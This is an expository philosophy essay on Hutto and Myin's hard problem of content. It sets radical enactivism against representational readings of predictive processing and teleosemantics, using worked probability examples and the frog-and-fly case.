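# The Hard Problem of Content: Radical Enactivism against Representational Predictive Processing

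## What is mental content, and what does predictive processing say the brain does?

Mental content is the part of a thought, a perception or any other mental state that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. If someone believes that a shop is open, the content of the belief is that the shop is open, and the belief is false if the shop is shut. Hardly anyone denies that adult humans have such states, but philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether there is also content in the vision that guides a hand to a cup, in the stages of processing behind that vision, or in the minds of animals without language.

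Much of this disagreement now concerns predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. Proponents usually describe the brain as having a model of the world, hypotheses and predictions, which all sound like things that can be true or false. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think this vocabulary is misleading. They defend radical enactivism, the view that basic cognition is skilled engagement with the world and involves no content. They challenge their opponents to explain how a state comes to have content at all, using only what the natural sciences recognise, and they call this the hard problem of content.

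### A map that is wrong about a bridge

A road map shows a bridge over a river, but a flood washed the bridge away last winter. A driver who trusts the map will reach the bank and have to turn round.

The paper and ink are the map's vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content. The content is that a bridge crosses the river below the village. The target is the real stretch of country the driver is using the map to get through, where the bridge is missing. These three are easy to mix up, and doing so causes much confusion about the mind. The vehicle has properties that the content lacks. The paper has a crease through the village, for example, but nobody thinks the map is wrong because the real village has no crease. Another vehicle could carry the same content, such as a phone screen or a sentence from a farmer who hasn't been down to the river lately. Only the content is false, because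 the real river has no bridge below the village.

A driver with a perfect map can also go the wrong way if she is mistaken about which village she is in. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, compare this to a perceiver settling on a false hypothesis, and distinguish it from having a map whose layout doesn't match the country.

Maps have content because surveyors and drivers agree on what the symbols stand for, and they can agree because they already have thoughts about rivers and bridges. Brain states can't get their content this way. If some inner reader had to interpret them, that reader's own states would need content, and we would have to explain where that content came from. The same question arises for states other than full-blown beliefs. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, argues that cognitive science relies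 on a kind of content that need not figure in beliefs or desires, and what follows mostly concerns this kind.

### Covariance and explanatory naturalism

Covariance is a reliable or lawful correlation between two states of affairs. Smoke covaries with fire, and in that sense carries information about it. The correlation need not be perfect; on many accounts, one thing need only make the other more likely. The bend in a thermostat's metal strip covaries with the temperature of the room, which explains why the boiler comes on, whether or not the strip is about the temperature. But covariance, unlike the map, does not seem able to be false. If a stage machine makes smoke without fire, an onlooker who shouts "fire" is mistaken, but nothing in the smoke is false. Roberts (2013), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of Hutto and Myin's book of that name, reports their general complaint that a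 correlation, however reliable, explains when an internal state will occur but not what the state means.

Explanatory naturalism is the demand that any account of the mind use only resources that the natural sciences recognise, such as causes, correlations, physical structure, natural selection and learning. In its strict form, it requires a theory to connect content with properties that are not themselves mental, semantic or normative. A theory that explained why an animal flees only by citing a state that "means fox" would not meet the demand, because it would leave the state's meaning unexplained. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* quotes Hutto's version, which requires a route from "non-semantic, non-contentful informational foundations" to a theory of content. Many philosophers who believe in content accept the demand and have spent decades on theories meant to satisfy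 it. The challenge therefore troubles them, though it need not trouble someone who treats content as a basic feature of the world that needs no explanation.

### How predictive processing works

Predictive processing is also called "predictive coding", "free energy minimisation" and "prediction error minimisation", and it is meant to cover everything from cellular biology to conscious experience (Sprevak 2024, *Predictive coding I*). In their primer *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, Wiese and Metzinger describe it as a computational framework that leaves open how neurons carry out the computation. They add that the theory's defenders do not all accept the same list of features. The steps below are the ones nearly all of them share.

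A rabbit in long grass hears a rustle that could come from a fox or the wind. The fox and the wind are hidden causes, because only the sound reaches the rabbit's ear. Wiese and Metzinger call working out the cause from the sound an inverse problem. It is fairly easy to work out what noise a fox would make, but there is no rule for identifying the fox from the noise.

So the theory starts with the easy direction. A generative model is a model of how hidden causes produce sensory signals, which a system uses to predict those signals. The smallest possible one for the rabbit has two ingredients. The prior is the probability of each cause before the sound arrives, and here foxes are the rarer visitors: 0.2 for a fox, 0.8 for the wind. The likelihood is the probability of a given signal if a given cause is at work. A fox makes a loud rustle with probability 0.9 and the wind makes one with probability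 0.3. (These two figures need not add up to one, since each supposes a different cause.)

Now there is a loud rustle. The posterior is the probability of each cause given the signal. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a loud rustle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
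| Fox | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43 |
| Wind | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57 |

The wind is still more probable, but the probability of a fox has more than doubled. The odds give the same result. Before the sound, the odds of fox to wind were one to four. A loud rustle is three times as probable with a fox as with the wind, so the odds after the sound are three to four. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next sound. If a second loud rustle comes from the same source, and the two rustles are independent given the cause, the odds become nine to four in favour of the fox, a probability of about 0.69.

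The 0.2 need not be fixed either. In predictive processing, the generative model has levels, with lower levels tracking quick, fine-grained changes and higher levels tracking slow ones. A higher level might track the time of day, and dusk would raise the prior for foxes on the level below. Kiefer and Hohwy give a similar example, in which a system estimates a barking dog's location from sound. If the dog's owner is around, a walk is likely, and the system should let new sounds shift its estimate more than it would if the dog were in its pen.

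With two causes and one sound, all this takes a minute with a pencil. The difficulty lies in the 0.42, which adds up the contributions of every possible cause. Wiese and Metzinger imagine a teacher who finds an anonymous note in blue ink and has three suspects, each of whom he can ask to write the note out again until one version matches. A brain has no such short list. Its possible causes are endless, and they interact and change while it is still working on them. For this reason the theory has the brain keep an approximate posterior, a working estimate of the hidden causes, which Kiefer and Hohwy call the recognition density, and improve it bit by bit. The rabbit's working estimate might start at 0.2 for the fox, and after one loud rustle it could do no better than arrive at 0.43. (Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is the usual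 yardstick for the remaining gap.)

The system improves its estimate by using prediction error, which is the difference between the signal it predicts from its current estimate and the signal it receives. The hypothesis "wind" mostly predicts a soft rustle, so a loud one produces a large error under "wind" and a small one under "fox". The hypothesis with the smaller error is the one that makes the signal more probable, so it has the higher likelihood.

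How far an error should move the estimate depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance and measures how tightly a quantity clusters around its average. Suppose the rabbit's brain is estimating how far away the rustle is. It expects ten metres, and the sound alone suggests six. If both have bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes' rule moves the estimate by the error multiplied by the sound's share of the total precision. If the two are equally precise, the estimate moves two metres, to eight. If the expectation is three times as precise as the sound, it moves only one, to nine. Repeated corrections of this kind can bring a system close to the result Bayes' rule would give, though Kiefer and Hohwy add that nothing guarantees this without further assumptions.

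Another way to get rid of an error is to change the signal. Active inference means acting so that predictions come true. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, illustrate it with someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. The intruder hypothesis explains the dim shapes well, and it also predicts that the figure will be easier to see with the light on. On this theory, reaching for the light switch begins as a prediction. The brain predicts how the muscles and joints would feel if the arm were moving to the switch, and the arm's movement removes the mismatch. The light then shows a pile of clothes on a chair, which does not fit the intruder hypothesis, so this time the brain drops the hypothesis. A rabbit that sits up and turns its head towards the rustle is doing the same sort of thing.

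Some of the theory's supporters add that an organism never has direct access to its surroundings and can only infer them from their effects on its senses. Wiese and Metzinger call this claim controversial, and the account above does not depend on it.

### Who disagrees with whom

Representationalists about predictive processing take the talk of models and hypotheses literally. Pain and Mann observe that a theory on which the brain encodes models of the world and computes predictions from them seems to require some justification for attributing content. Kiefer and Hohwy try to provide it by arguing that the generative model as a whole represents the environment through structural resemblance, meaning that relations among internal states preserve relations among external things. Each part of the model gets its content from its place in the whole. They are answering, among others, Michael Anderson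 and Anthony Chemero, who objected that the theory relies on an ambiguity between two senses of "prediction", one in which a person forecasts the weather and another in which activity in one group of neurons anticipates activity in another. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that a top-down signal in the cortex is the vehicle of a prediction and also has content about the world.

Radical enactivists accept much of the neuroscience but reject that last step. Their thesis covers basic minds, those that work without language and the social practices that come with it, which includes most of what animals do and much of human perceiving and acting. It does not deny that a person who states that the bridge is down has mental content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that positing informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism, and that organisms are instead sensitive to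 covariance. In *Evolving Enactivism*, a series of posts about their later book, they apply this to the brain. They hold that brain activity influences and mediates what an organism does by keeping up connections with particular features of the world, and that it represents nothing. Michael Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson have extended the approach to predictive processing itself, arguing that the theory does not need representations.

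A third group suspects that part of the quarrel is about words. Mark Rowlands has argued that there is no non-arbitrary fact about which properties a thing must have to count as a mental representation, so asking whether minds contain them is a bad question. Hutto and Myin (2018), in *Much ado about nothing?*, concede this when "representation" is left undefined. They answer that once the parties stipulate what they mean by the term, they can disagree about something real, and that giving up representations would change how the sciences conceive of minds. Dołęga, Roelofs and Schlicht (2018), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the dispute, suggest that some of the conflict may arise because enactivists are describing how a whole organism copes with its surroundings, while representationalists are looking for the mechanisms inside it. This seems right, but it does not settle the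 disagreement over the rabbit example.

Suppose the rabbit hears two loud rustles and bolts, but the wind made both. All sides can agree that something in its brain changed with the sound, that past encounters had tuned this change, and that the change made the rabbit run. A representationalist adds that the rabbit was in a state with the content that a fox was probably near, and that this state was inaccurate in the way the map is inaccurate about the bridge. A radical enactivist holds that the rabbit ran needlessly but that nothing inside it was false. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the rabbit represents foxes or only responds well to them, because the 0.2 and the 0.9 are figures in a scientist's description of the rabbit. The two sides disagree about whether anything in the rabbit stands for those figures.

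## Why do Hutto and Myin think that no natural relation produces content?

A rabbit that runs from the wind wastes its effort, but on the radical enactivist view it makes no other kind of mistake. Hutto and Myin argue for this in four steps in *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013).

1. The only information that a naturalistic explanation can use is covariance.
2. Covariance is not truth, reference or any other condition of satisfaction. (A condition of satisfaction is the way the world must be for a belief to be true, or for a wish to come true.)
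3. So covariance does not constitute content.
4. So anyone who holds that basic cognition involves content must find another natural source for it or give up explanatory naturalism.

### Tree rings and the word "information"

A forester who counts forty rings in a stump can conclude that the tree was forty years old because rings and years go together. Hutto and Myin take their definition of information from cases like this. Van den Herik (2014) quotes the definition in *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough*, a master's thesis that reconstructs their argument closely. The definition requires that two things covary lawfully or reliably enough, and "reliably enough" lets it cover theories that need only a decent correlation.

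People also use "information" for the content of a message, as when a leaflet gives the wrong information about bus times. A naturalist can't begin there, since content is what needs explaining. Hutto and Myin hold that covariance is the only scientifically credible sense of the word, though van den Herik presents this as their starting assumption, not something they prove. If they are right, an animal can't pick up content from its surroundings. The light that reaches a frog's eye covaries with whatever reflected it, but if the light has no content, the eye can't extract any.

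A numerical example shows what covariance lacks. Suppose someone watches a valley for a hundred evenings. There is a fire on twenty of them, and smoke on sixteen of those twenty. On eight of the other eighty evenings, smoke drifts over from an open-air theatre's smoke machine.

| | Smoke | No smoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | 16 | 4 |
| No fire | 8 | 72 |

Smoke raises the probability of fire from 0.20 to 16/24, or about 0.67. Fire raises the probability of smoke from 0.24 to 16/20, or 0.80. Both probabilities rise by a factor of about 3.3, and the two factors would be equal whatever numbers we put in the table. This is because each factor is the probability of smoke and fire together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities, 0.16 / (0.20 × 0.24). Mann and Pain (2021) note in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that philosophers in this area often measure correlation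 by mutual information. Mutual information is a weighted average of the logarithms of such ratios over all four cells, so smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire carries about smoke.

Unlike covariance, content isn't symmetric. A belief about a fire doesn't make the fire about the belief. If covariance were enough for content, the world would represent an animal's brain states as much as those states represented the world, and there would be content even in places where no animal had ever been. Van den Herik quotes Hutto's 2008 remark that "the world would be everywhere silently referring or marking truths about itself".

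The symmetry isn't enough to make the argument, because a theory could add that only states inside an organism count. The eight evenings of smoke without fire are a bigger problem for such a theory, because they only weaken the correlation and nothing in the smoke is false. Nothing in the stump is false either. In some years a tree grows two rings, and people who date wood call the extra one a "false ring", but they mean that it misleads anyone who counts the rings, not that the wood misrepresents the year.

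Covariance also does not supply the logical relations between contents. The philosopher Mohan Matthen harshly criticizes most of the book in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, but he agrees with it on this point and gives an example. Suppose Sally believes that it is Sunday, and also believes that if it is Sunday the shop is shut. We expect her to conclude that the shop is shut. But if all we know is that one of her states covaries with its being Sunday, and another with the truth of the conditional, we have no reason to expect the two states to produce a third.

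### What "constitute" requires

Constituting something is more than accompanying it. Nearly every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart doesn't constitute having kidneys. By contrast, being a closed figure with three straight sides does constitute being a triangle, because nothing more is needed. So if covariance constituted content, every case of covariance would be a case of content, and one clear exception would refute the claim. Tree rings are an exception, since they covary with a tree's age but have no content. Even if every contentful state covaried with its target, covariance might still only accompany content, as hearts accompany kidneys.

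This is a limited result, because covariance might be one ingredient of content even if it doesn't constitute content, just as flour is one ingredient of bread. Matthen thinks Hutto and Myin miss this. He quotes them as concluding that a theory of content will need a kind of information "meatier than covariance", and replies that it needs only covariance plus the right organisation. Suppose a drawing of a face consists of circles, lines and an oval. Cells in one part of the visual system might respond to the separate shapes, and each response merely covaries with a shape. The fusiform face area, a brain region involved in recognising faces, becomes active only if the shapes are in the right arrangement. On Matthen's view, states have content when they belong to a system that treats them in accordance with the logic of the information they carry.

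Hutto and Myin could answer that this only moves the problem, because something still has to explain, without assuming content, why activity in the face area means "that is a face" and not "that is an oval with some marks on it". But Matthen seems right that step 3 alone requires only something besides covariance, not necessarily a richer kind of information.

In his review of *Radicalizing enactivism*, Roberts notes another gap, which is that the chapter on natural theories of content leaves out Jerry Fodor's 1987 theory of asymmetric dependence. On that theory, a rabbit's alarm state could mean "fox" even if the wind often sets it off, provided the wind does so only because foxes do. If foxes no longer set off the alarm, the wind wouldn't either, but the alarm could stop responding to the wind and still respond to foxes. This one-way dependence would provide a standard of error without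 appealing to selection. Roberts guesses that Hutto and Myin would group the theory with the simpler covariance theories, but says it would take more work to show that it fails in the same way.

Someone who finds no natural source of content could still keep content by treating it as something in addition to the physical. Van den Herik explains that content would then be like conscious experience in David Chalmers's theory, which is real but doesn't reduce to anything physical, and that naturalists would have to look for laws connecting content with physical states instead of explaining it. Hutto and Myin would rather say that basic minds have no content.

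### How selection is meant to supply a standard of error

Natural selection is the other obvious candidate for the source of content. According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content comes from what the state was selected or learned to do. Hutto and Myin agree with those who think teleosemantics is the most promising option for a naturalist.

The central idea is proper function, the effect that something is supposed to have given its design. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped. So pumping is the heart's function and thumping isn't. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so it falls short of a standard, even though nobody set that standard.

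Hearts have functions but aren't about anything, so function alone doesn't give content. Ruth Millikan, whose version Mann and Pain defend, adds a signal that passes between a sender and a receiver that have become adapted to each other. In their main example, a honey bee that has found food dances in the hive, and other bees fly where the dance directs them. The receivers' function is to reach the food, and they perform it in the normal way only if some feature of the dance corresponds to where the food is. The signal's content is the state of affairs it is supposed to correspond to. If the bees follow a dance to a bare hillside, the dance lacks that correspondence, and on Millikan's theory it is false. The receivers' function fixes what the dance is supposed to match, so a run of false dances wouldn't change its content.

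Hutto and Myin accept much of this. In a passage that Mann and Pain quote, they allow that many internal states of animals are reliably caused by features of the environment, tend to produce certain effects, and were selected because of both. They deny that this gives a state the function of saying that "things stand thus and so". Its function may only be to guide the animal's responses.

Hutto and Myin also ask which part of a teleosemantic theory supplies the content. In some versions, such as Fred Dretske's, a state covaries with something and then acquires the function of indicating it. If covariance carries no content, function has to provide all of it. The organism would then create content by using a signal, rather than consume content already in it. It therefore matters a great deal whether biological functions are precise enough to give a state one content and not another.

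### The frog, the fly and the black dot

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, these were mostly flies, and flies were food. A frog will also snap at a piece of black paper that an experimenter waves. Suppose that some state in the frog represents the thing it snaps at. There are at least three candidates for the state's content, and whether the frog misrepresents the paper depends on which one is correct.

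| In front of the frog | If the content is "fly" | If the content is "food" | If the content is "small dark moving thing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary fly | true | true | true |
| A poisonous fly | true | false | true |
| A piece of black paper | false | false | true |

Whether the frog is wrong about the paper depends on which column we choose. So a theory that gives no way to choose a column doesn't yet provide a standard of error, however many functions it identifies in the frog.

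Natural selection seems unable to determine under which description a frog represents its prey. Frogs that caught more flies left more young, but they also caught more food and more small dark moving things, and the evolutionary explanation is true whichever description we use. Evan Thompson's 2018 review of Hutto and Myin's later book, *Evolving Enactivism*, repeats the line they borrow from Fodor, that Darwin "cares how many flies you eat", but not under what description you eat them.

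A statement or relation is extensional if it makes no difference how we describe the things in it. In Matthen's example, if someone wrestles his neighbour, and the neighbour is the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, then he is wrestling the tallest man in Regina, whether he knows it or not. But he may believe that he is wrestling his neighbour without believing that he is wrestling the tallest man in Regina. Belief is therefore intensional, with an s, which means that its content presents a thing under one description and not under another, even if both descriptions fit. (Intentionality, with a t, is the directedness of a mental state at something.) Hutto and Myin object that selectionist explanations are extensional, and so biology "lacks the resources for specifying under which guise" a state represents its target.

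Mann and Pain reply that this conflates two demands. They accept that a theory of content must explain how a state can be true or false, and they think Millikan's theory does so, since a signal can fail to match what its receiver needs it to match. But they don't accept that every contentful state must present its object under a particular description. Philosophers mostly use such modes of presentation to explain puzzles such as how someone can think that the evening star is bright but doubt that the morning star is, when both are Venus. Millikan deals with these puzzles without modes of presentation.

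This may be right about Venus, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. "The evening star" and "the morning star" are two descriptions of one planet, while flies and pieces of paper are different things. A theory has to say which of them would make the frog's state true, and that is a question about truth, not only about description. Millikan's approach does help here. The receiver is whatever in the frog catches and swallows, and its job is to feed the frog. Paper doesn't help with that, which rules out "small dark moving thing", and the poisonous fly counts against "fly". That leaves "food", or something close to it. Defenders of teleosemantics have disagreed about this case, but it isn't obvious that they have no way to choose between the candidates.

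Hutto and Myin also respond to some biologists and philosophers who would combine all the descriptions into one inclusive content, so that the frog represents a small, dark, moving, nutritious fly. Even if someone found a principled way to assign such contents, they argue, the contents would come from the frog's evolutionary past and wouldn't cause anything now. Such contents could help to explain why frogs snap at these things, but not how a frog does it. They add that the frog's sensitivity to covariances and the history that produced it already fully explain its behaviour. In their words, "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy." On this view, a frog that snaps at paper has failed as a stopped heart has failed, without representing anything falsely.

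The comparison with the heart is a little unfair to Millikan, because bee dances do their work by corresponding to something and hearts don't. Hutto and Myin themselves say that correspondences between an organism and its environment explain why its behaviour succeeds. So they need to say what falsity requires beyond a correspondence that ought to hold and doesn't. They answer, quoting Huw Price, that it requires the kind of standard that language users accept when they "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". Someone who says that the bridge is standing is wrong if it has gone, even if saying so gets him everything he wants. The frog has no standard beyond what fed its ancestors. A teleosemanticist will think that this demands too much for truth, and more facts about frogs probably wouldn't settle the disagreement.

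### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin keep the biological part of teleosemantics, drop its claim to explain content, and call the result teleosemiotics. Flies are the frog's target because its ancestors lived by catching them. Hutto and Myin call this directedness ur-intentionality, and it involves no condition under which the animal's state would be true or accurate. In Hutto's earlier account, as van den Herik summarises it, the directedness belongs to the whole animal, not to an inner state, and shows in its behaviour. A snap at a piece of paper is a misalignment between the animal and the world.

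Doing without content is harder when the target is absent. Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, raised the example of birdsong in a comment on Hutto and Myin's post about the frog. A young bird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, it does the equivalent of babbling, and it slowly learns to match the adult's song by listening to itself. If someone deafens it, it never matches the song. Thomson argues that the bird's brain must have stored a template of that particular song and must compute how the bird's current singing differs from it. Myin replies that hearing the adult changed the bird's brain in a specific way, and that these changes later affect how it learns to sing. He sees no need for stored content. He calls this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk.

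Part of this exchange is about words, because Thomson says that by a contentful representation he means only an internal map that has the right function and that an animal steers by. But the comparison between the bird's song and a template is the same sort of thing as a prediction error. If Myin's reply works for the bird, an enactivist can try applying it to the predicting brain.

Thompson, a leading enactivist, agrees that basic cognition doesn't involve inner states that stand for things outside, but he isn't satisfied with ur-intentionality. He thinks a target always appears to an animal in some way, as relevant or significant given its skills and needs, and he counts this as non-representational content. He says Hutto and Myin give no argument that basic cognition lacks such content. They allow that things can look or feel a certain way to an animal, but deny that this amounts to content.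 Since they define content by truth or accuracy and Thompson doesn't, the two positions are closer than they sound.

Matthen raises a deeper worry. He asks what makes cognition directed at anything if it just is interaction with the world, since wrestling is an interaction too. The teleosemiotic answer would appeal to the animal's history. The frog is directed at flies because catching flies explains why it snaps at all. This distinguishes the frog from another of Matthen's comparisons, the Sun warming someone's hair. But it leaves the directedness in the past, and Hutto and Myin made much the same complaint about teleosemantic contents.

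Hutto and Myin think that adult humans do have content, and that they get it from one another. Thompson describes the proposal in two stages. First, people respond to each other, imitate each other and attend to the same things, none of which requires content. Then they develop public symbols and norms for using them, above all the practice of making claims, in which a person has to represent things as being a certain way independently of what anyone says about them. He complains that the proposal lacks a worked-out model of how the second stage grows from the first.

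Ur-intentionality, or directedness without content, matters to this account of social practices as well as to the frog example. An opponent could argue that learning a social practice requires thinking, that thinking is always directed at something, and that directedness always involves content. The practice would then presuppose the content it was supposed to explain. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, say that progress requires abandoning the assumption that intentionality is always contentful. If the first learners could be directed at things and at each other without content, the explanation is not circular.

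### Do they claim that nobody can naturalise content?

In 2013, Hutto and Myin declared informational content incompatible with naturalism and, as Mann and Pain report, called the teleosemantic project "forlorn". Reviewers mostly took them at their word. Matthen describes *Radicalizing enactivism* as an attempt to show that theories of content are "utterly hopeless". Nikolai Alksnis, who reviewed the book in 2016, took the hard problem to mean that we must either explain how content arises from covariance, which doesn't seem possible within naturalism, or give up content altogether. He was puzzled that Hutto and Myin then kept content for language users. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, calls the problem a set of reasons against naturalistic accounts of content. Roberts describes it more mildly, as a challenge that the existing theories fail to meet.

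After their second book, Hutto and Myin stated the claim more carefully. The problem, they wrote, is "hard, even impossibly so, for some naturalistic theories of content but not others". They say it is impossible for theories with overly narrow resources, and that those limited to covariance, structural resemblance and biological function will fall short. They include resemblance because structural matches are plentiful in nature and have no built-in standard of correctness, which bears directly on Kiefer and Hohwy. Their own account draws on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology and social neuroscience. They call this relaxed naturalism, on which philosophy and science constrain each other but neither must reduce to the other. They say they are not eliminativists about content.

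So they claim more than that nobody has naturalised content yet, but less than that nobody can. Their argument is stronger for covariance than for selected functions. It comes close to proving that covariance alone doesn't produce content, a conclusion that even Matthen, as well as Mann and Pain, accept. For selected functions, it depends on the view that a signal can fail to match the world as it should without being false, and on the view that content adds nothing to the explanation of what a frog does. The second view, if true, is a reason not to posit content in frogs, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

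Marcin Miłkowski (2015) rejects even the careful version. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, he argues that naturalistic theories had solved the problem long before Hutto and Myin named it, and that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard to basic and linguistic minds.

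## Has the hard problem of content already been solved, or does it prove too much?

Miłkowski agrees that covariance doesn't constitute content, and his reason applies to similarity and control too. A relation holds only between things that exist. If a relation between a vehicle and its target constituted content, no content could be false, because a belief in a bridge that doesn't exist would have no target. Miłkowski thinks that the philosophers whom Hutto and Myin attack have understood this for decades, and that this is why each of them adds something to covariance.

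### What the older theories add

Miłkowski credits four philosophers with solving the hard problem. Suppose a monkey has an inner state that usually occurs when it sees a ripe red berry, and one day a red plastic bead sets it off. Miłkowski doesn't use this example, but the four philosophers' theories would treat it roughly as follows.

| Philosopher | Addition to covariance | Why the state is false |
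| --- | --- | --- |
| Fred Dretske | a function of indicating | It has the function of indicating a berry, and there is no berry. |
| Ruth Millikan | a user that needs a match | Whatever in the monkey uses the state to get food needs a berry to be there. |
| Jerry Fodor | one-way dependence | Beads set the state off only because berries do. |
| Mark Bickhard | guidance of action | It indicates that reaching will bring food, and reaching will bring a bead. |

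Miłkowski explains Dretske's theory most fully. A state can't indicate a berry if no berry is there, so indication is never false. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it. Miłkowski's example is visual hallucination in someone with failing eyesight, whose visual pathway may become active as if a strange figure were present. This activity indicates nothing, but it still has the function of indicating what is in the scene, so it can misrepresent the scene. Miłkowski finds several faults in Dretske's account, including an imprecise notion of function, but thinks it solves the problem "at least in principle".

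Miłkowski also denies that covariance is the only scientifically respectable kind of information. Control information, an idea he takes from the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay, is the difference a signal makes to what its receiver is ready to do. The lamp on a stereo has only two states, but when it goes dark it can change many of the listener's later choices. A computer display has thousands of points, but they make no difference to a blind person without a screen reader. Miłkowski concedes that control isn't content either, because something has to set a standard for proper control, and he gets that standard from biological function.

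This returns the dispute to the example of the frog. Salis notes that Hutto and Myin, replying to Miłkowski in *Evolving Enactivism*, mostly argue against teleosemantics. They still hold that a state can fail in its function without being false. Miłkowski also argues that indicating is already a simple form of predication. To indicate that a berry is ripe is to ascribe ripeness to the berry, and a function of indicating has the same form.

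This probably doesn't help. Forty rings in a stump indicate that the tree was forty years old. The sentence reporting this has a subject and a predicate, but that is no reason to think the stump has them. If indicating involved ascribing a property, stumps would ascribe properties too, which conflicts with Miłkowski's own view that information isn't content. If it doesn't, the ascribing has to come from the function, and Hutto and Myin can ask how. So the claim that the problem was "solved long ago" is too strong, but Miłkowski is right that refuting covariance alone doesn't refute these four theories.

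### The charge of semantic nihilism

An argument proves too much if it would equally establish something we know to be false. Miłkowski thinks the hard problem of content does this. Hutto and Myin accept that speech has content but deny that basic minds do, and Miłkowski sees no better theory of content for speech than for brains. Alfred Tarski gave an exact definition of truth for formal languages in 1933, but stressed that it doesn't work for natural ones. We can still state truth conditions for simple English sentences. For example, "The bridge is standing" is true if and only if the bridge is standing. Miłkowski says scientists who model early vision can likewise state when a simple perceptual state is accurate. Neither field has a complete theory, so he thinks an objection to content in perception applies equally to content in speech.

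Miłkowski argues that if Hutto and Myin applied the objection to both, they would end up with semantic nihilism, the view that nothing is ever true or false. This view can't be true, because then at least one thing would be true, and anyone who argues for it has to put forward premises as true. Miłkowski therefore gives radical enactivists a choice between accepting representations in basic minds and accepting nihilism.

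The case against nihilism is good, but it establishes only that content exists somewhere, which is compatible with content beginning with speech. The charge of a double standard therefore holds only if speech does not differ in a relevant way from the rest of cognition. Hutto and Myin reply that it does, because speech belongs to practices with public norms.

### How speech could acquire content

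Suppose some people living beside a river don't yet make claims. When the water is high, one of them shouts and the others stay away from the bank. Someone who shouts on a dry day annoys his neighbours, who ignore him next time. Their descendants do make claims. When one of them says that the bridge is standing, another can ask how he knows, and he has to take it back if the bridge is down. On the radical enactivist account, this sort of standard makes his statement true or false, without any contentful state in his brain beforehand.

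Hutto and Myin present the philosopher's job here as producing "sketches of plausible explanations". In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh is sympathetic but, like Thompson, finds few details in their work or in Hutto and Satne's. *The primacy of skilled intentionality* (2015), a commentary on Hutto and Satne, raises the question of how humans first came to conform to one another. Directedness without content may remove the circularity, but it doesn't explain how that conformity began.

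Another problem is that people can agree on something false. If a flood destroys a bridge at night, everyone in the village may agree in the morning that it is standing. So Hutto and Myin's account needs people to correct one another by how things are, and not only by what others accept. It is hard to explain how people do this without states that are already about the bridge. A teleosemanticist can also point out that habits of correction consist of causes and effects shaped by learning. If social history can turn these into a standard of truth, Hutto and Myin need to explain why evolutionary history can't.

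Hutto and Myin can't reply that social norms are natural and biological functions aren't. Salis points out that their own test of naturalism, taken from Michael Wheeler, is weak. Wheeler calls it the Muggle constraint, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, and it rules out only "spooky stuff". Biological functions pass easily. Hutto and Myin therefore have to rely on their claim that functions are the wrong kind of norm. Their position is consistent, but naturalism alone doesn't support it.

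Raleigh also finds a double standard in the idea of ur-intentionality, or directedness without content. He borrows Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary animals called kimus. A mutation makes a kimu fond of red, so each morning it climbs towards something red on a hilltop. This happens to keep it away from predators called snorfs, and the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the kimu's inner state is about the absence of snorfs, even if no living kimu has ever met one. Raleigh argues that the target of ur-intentionality would be equally strange, since the same history fixes it. Hutto and Satne accept that such targets are somewhat indeterminate, because they aren't contents. Raleigh replies that defenders of teleosemantics can also accept indeterminate contents in simple animals and expect more determinate ones in complex minds.

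### Sellars's parrot

The principled case for treating speech differently is older than radical enactivism. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that perceptual episodes can justify knowledge by themselves. Salis illustrates the point with a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The squawk covaries with red things, but the parrot doesn't know what follows from it, for instance that the thing isn't green. On Sellars's view, someone who knows that a thing is red must be able to give reasons and draw conclusions. Salis thinks Hutto and Myin revive this criticism in their point about covariance, without mentioning it.

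The comparison supports Hutto and Myin about the parrot, but one can accept it and still hold that animals have representations. Sellars also recognised "picturing", in which an organism's states map features of its surroundings without making any claim about them. Huw Price, whom Hutto and Myin quote on the norms of language, similarly distinguishes representations that track the environment from those that have a role in reasoning. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's post, Carl Sachs asks how they can treat Price as an ally if they deny that tracking representations exist. They could reply that tracking is real but involves no content, in which case their disagreement with Price is mainly verbal.

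### Is there a kink in nature?

Hutto and Myin themselves use the word "kink" for the difference in kind between basic minds and minds capable of contentful thought. They deny that it leaves a gap in nature, since evolution gave our ancestors the capacities for social learning that made the practices behind contentful thought possible. Moyal-Sharrock (2021), in *From Deed to Word*, defends a version of enactivism without the kink. Because Hutto and Myin allow that other animals would gain new cognitive capacities if they mastered the same practices, she thinks humans have only gone further along the same route. Following Wittgenstein, she treats language as an extension of natural reactions. For example, a hurt child cries, and adults teach it exclamations and later sentences to use instead.

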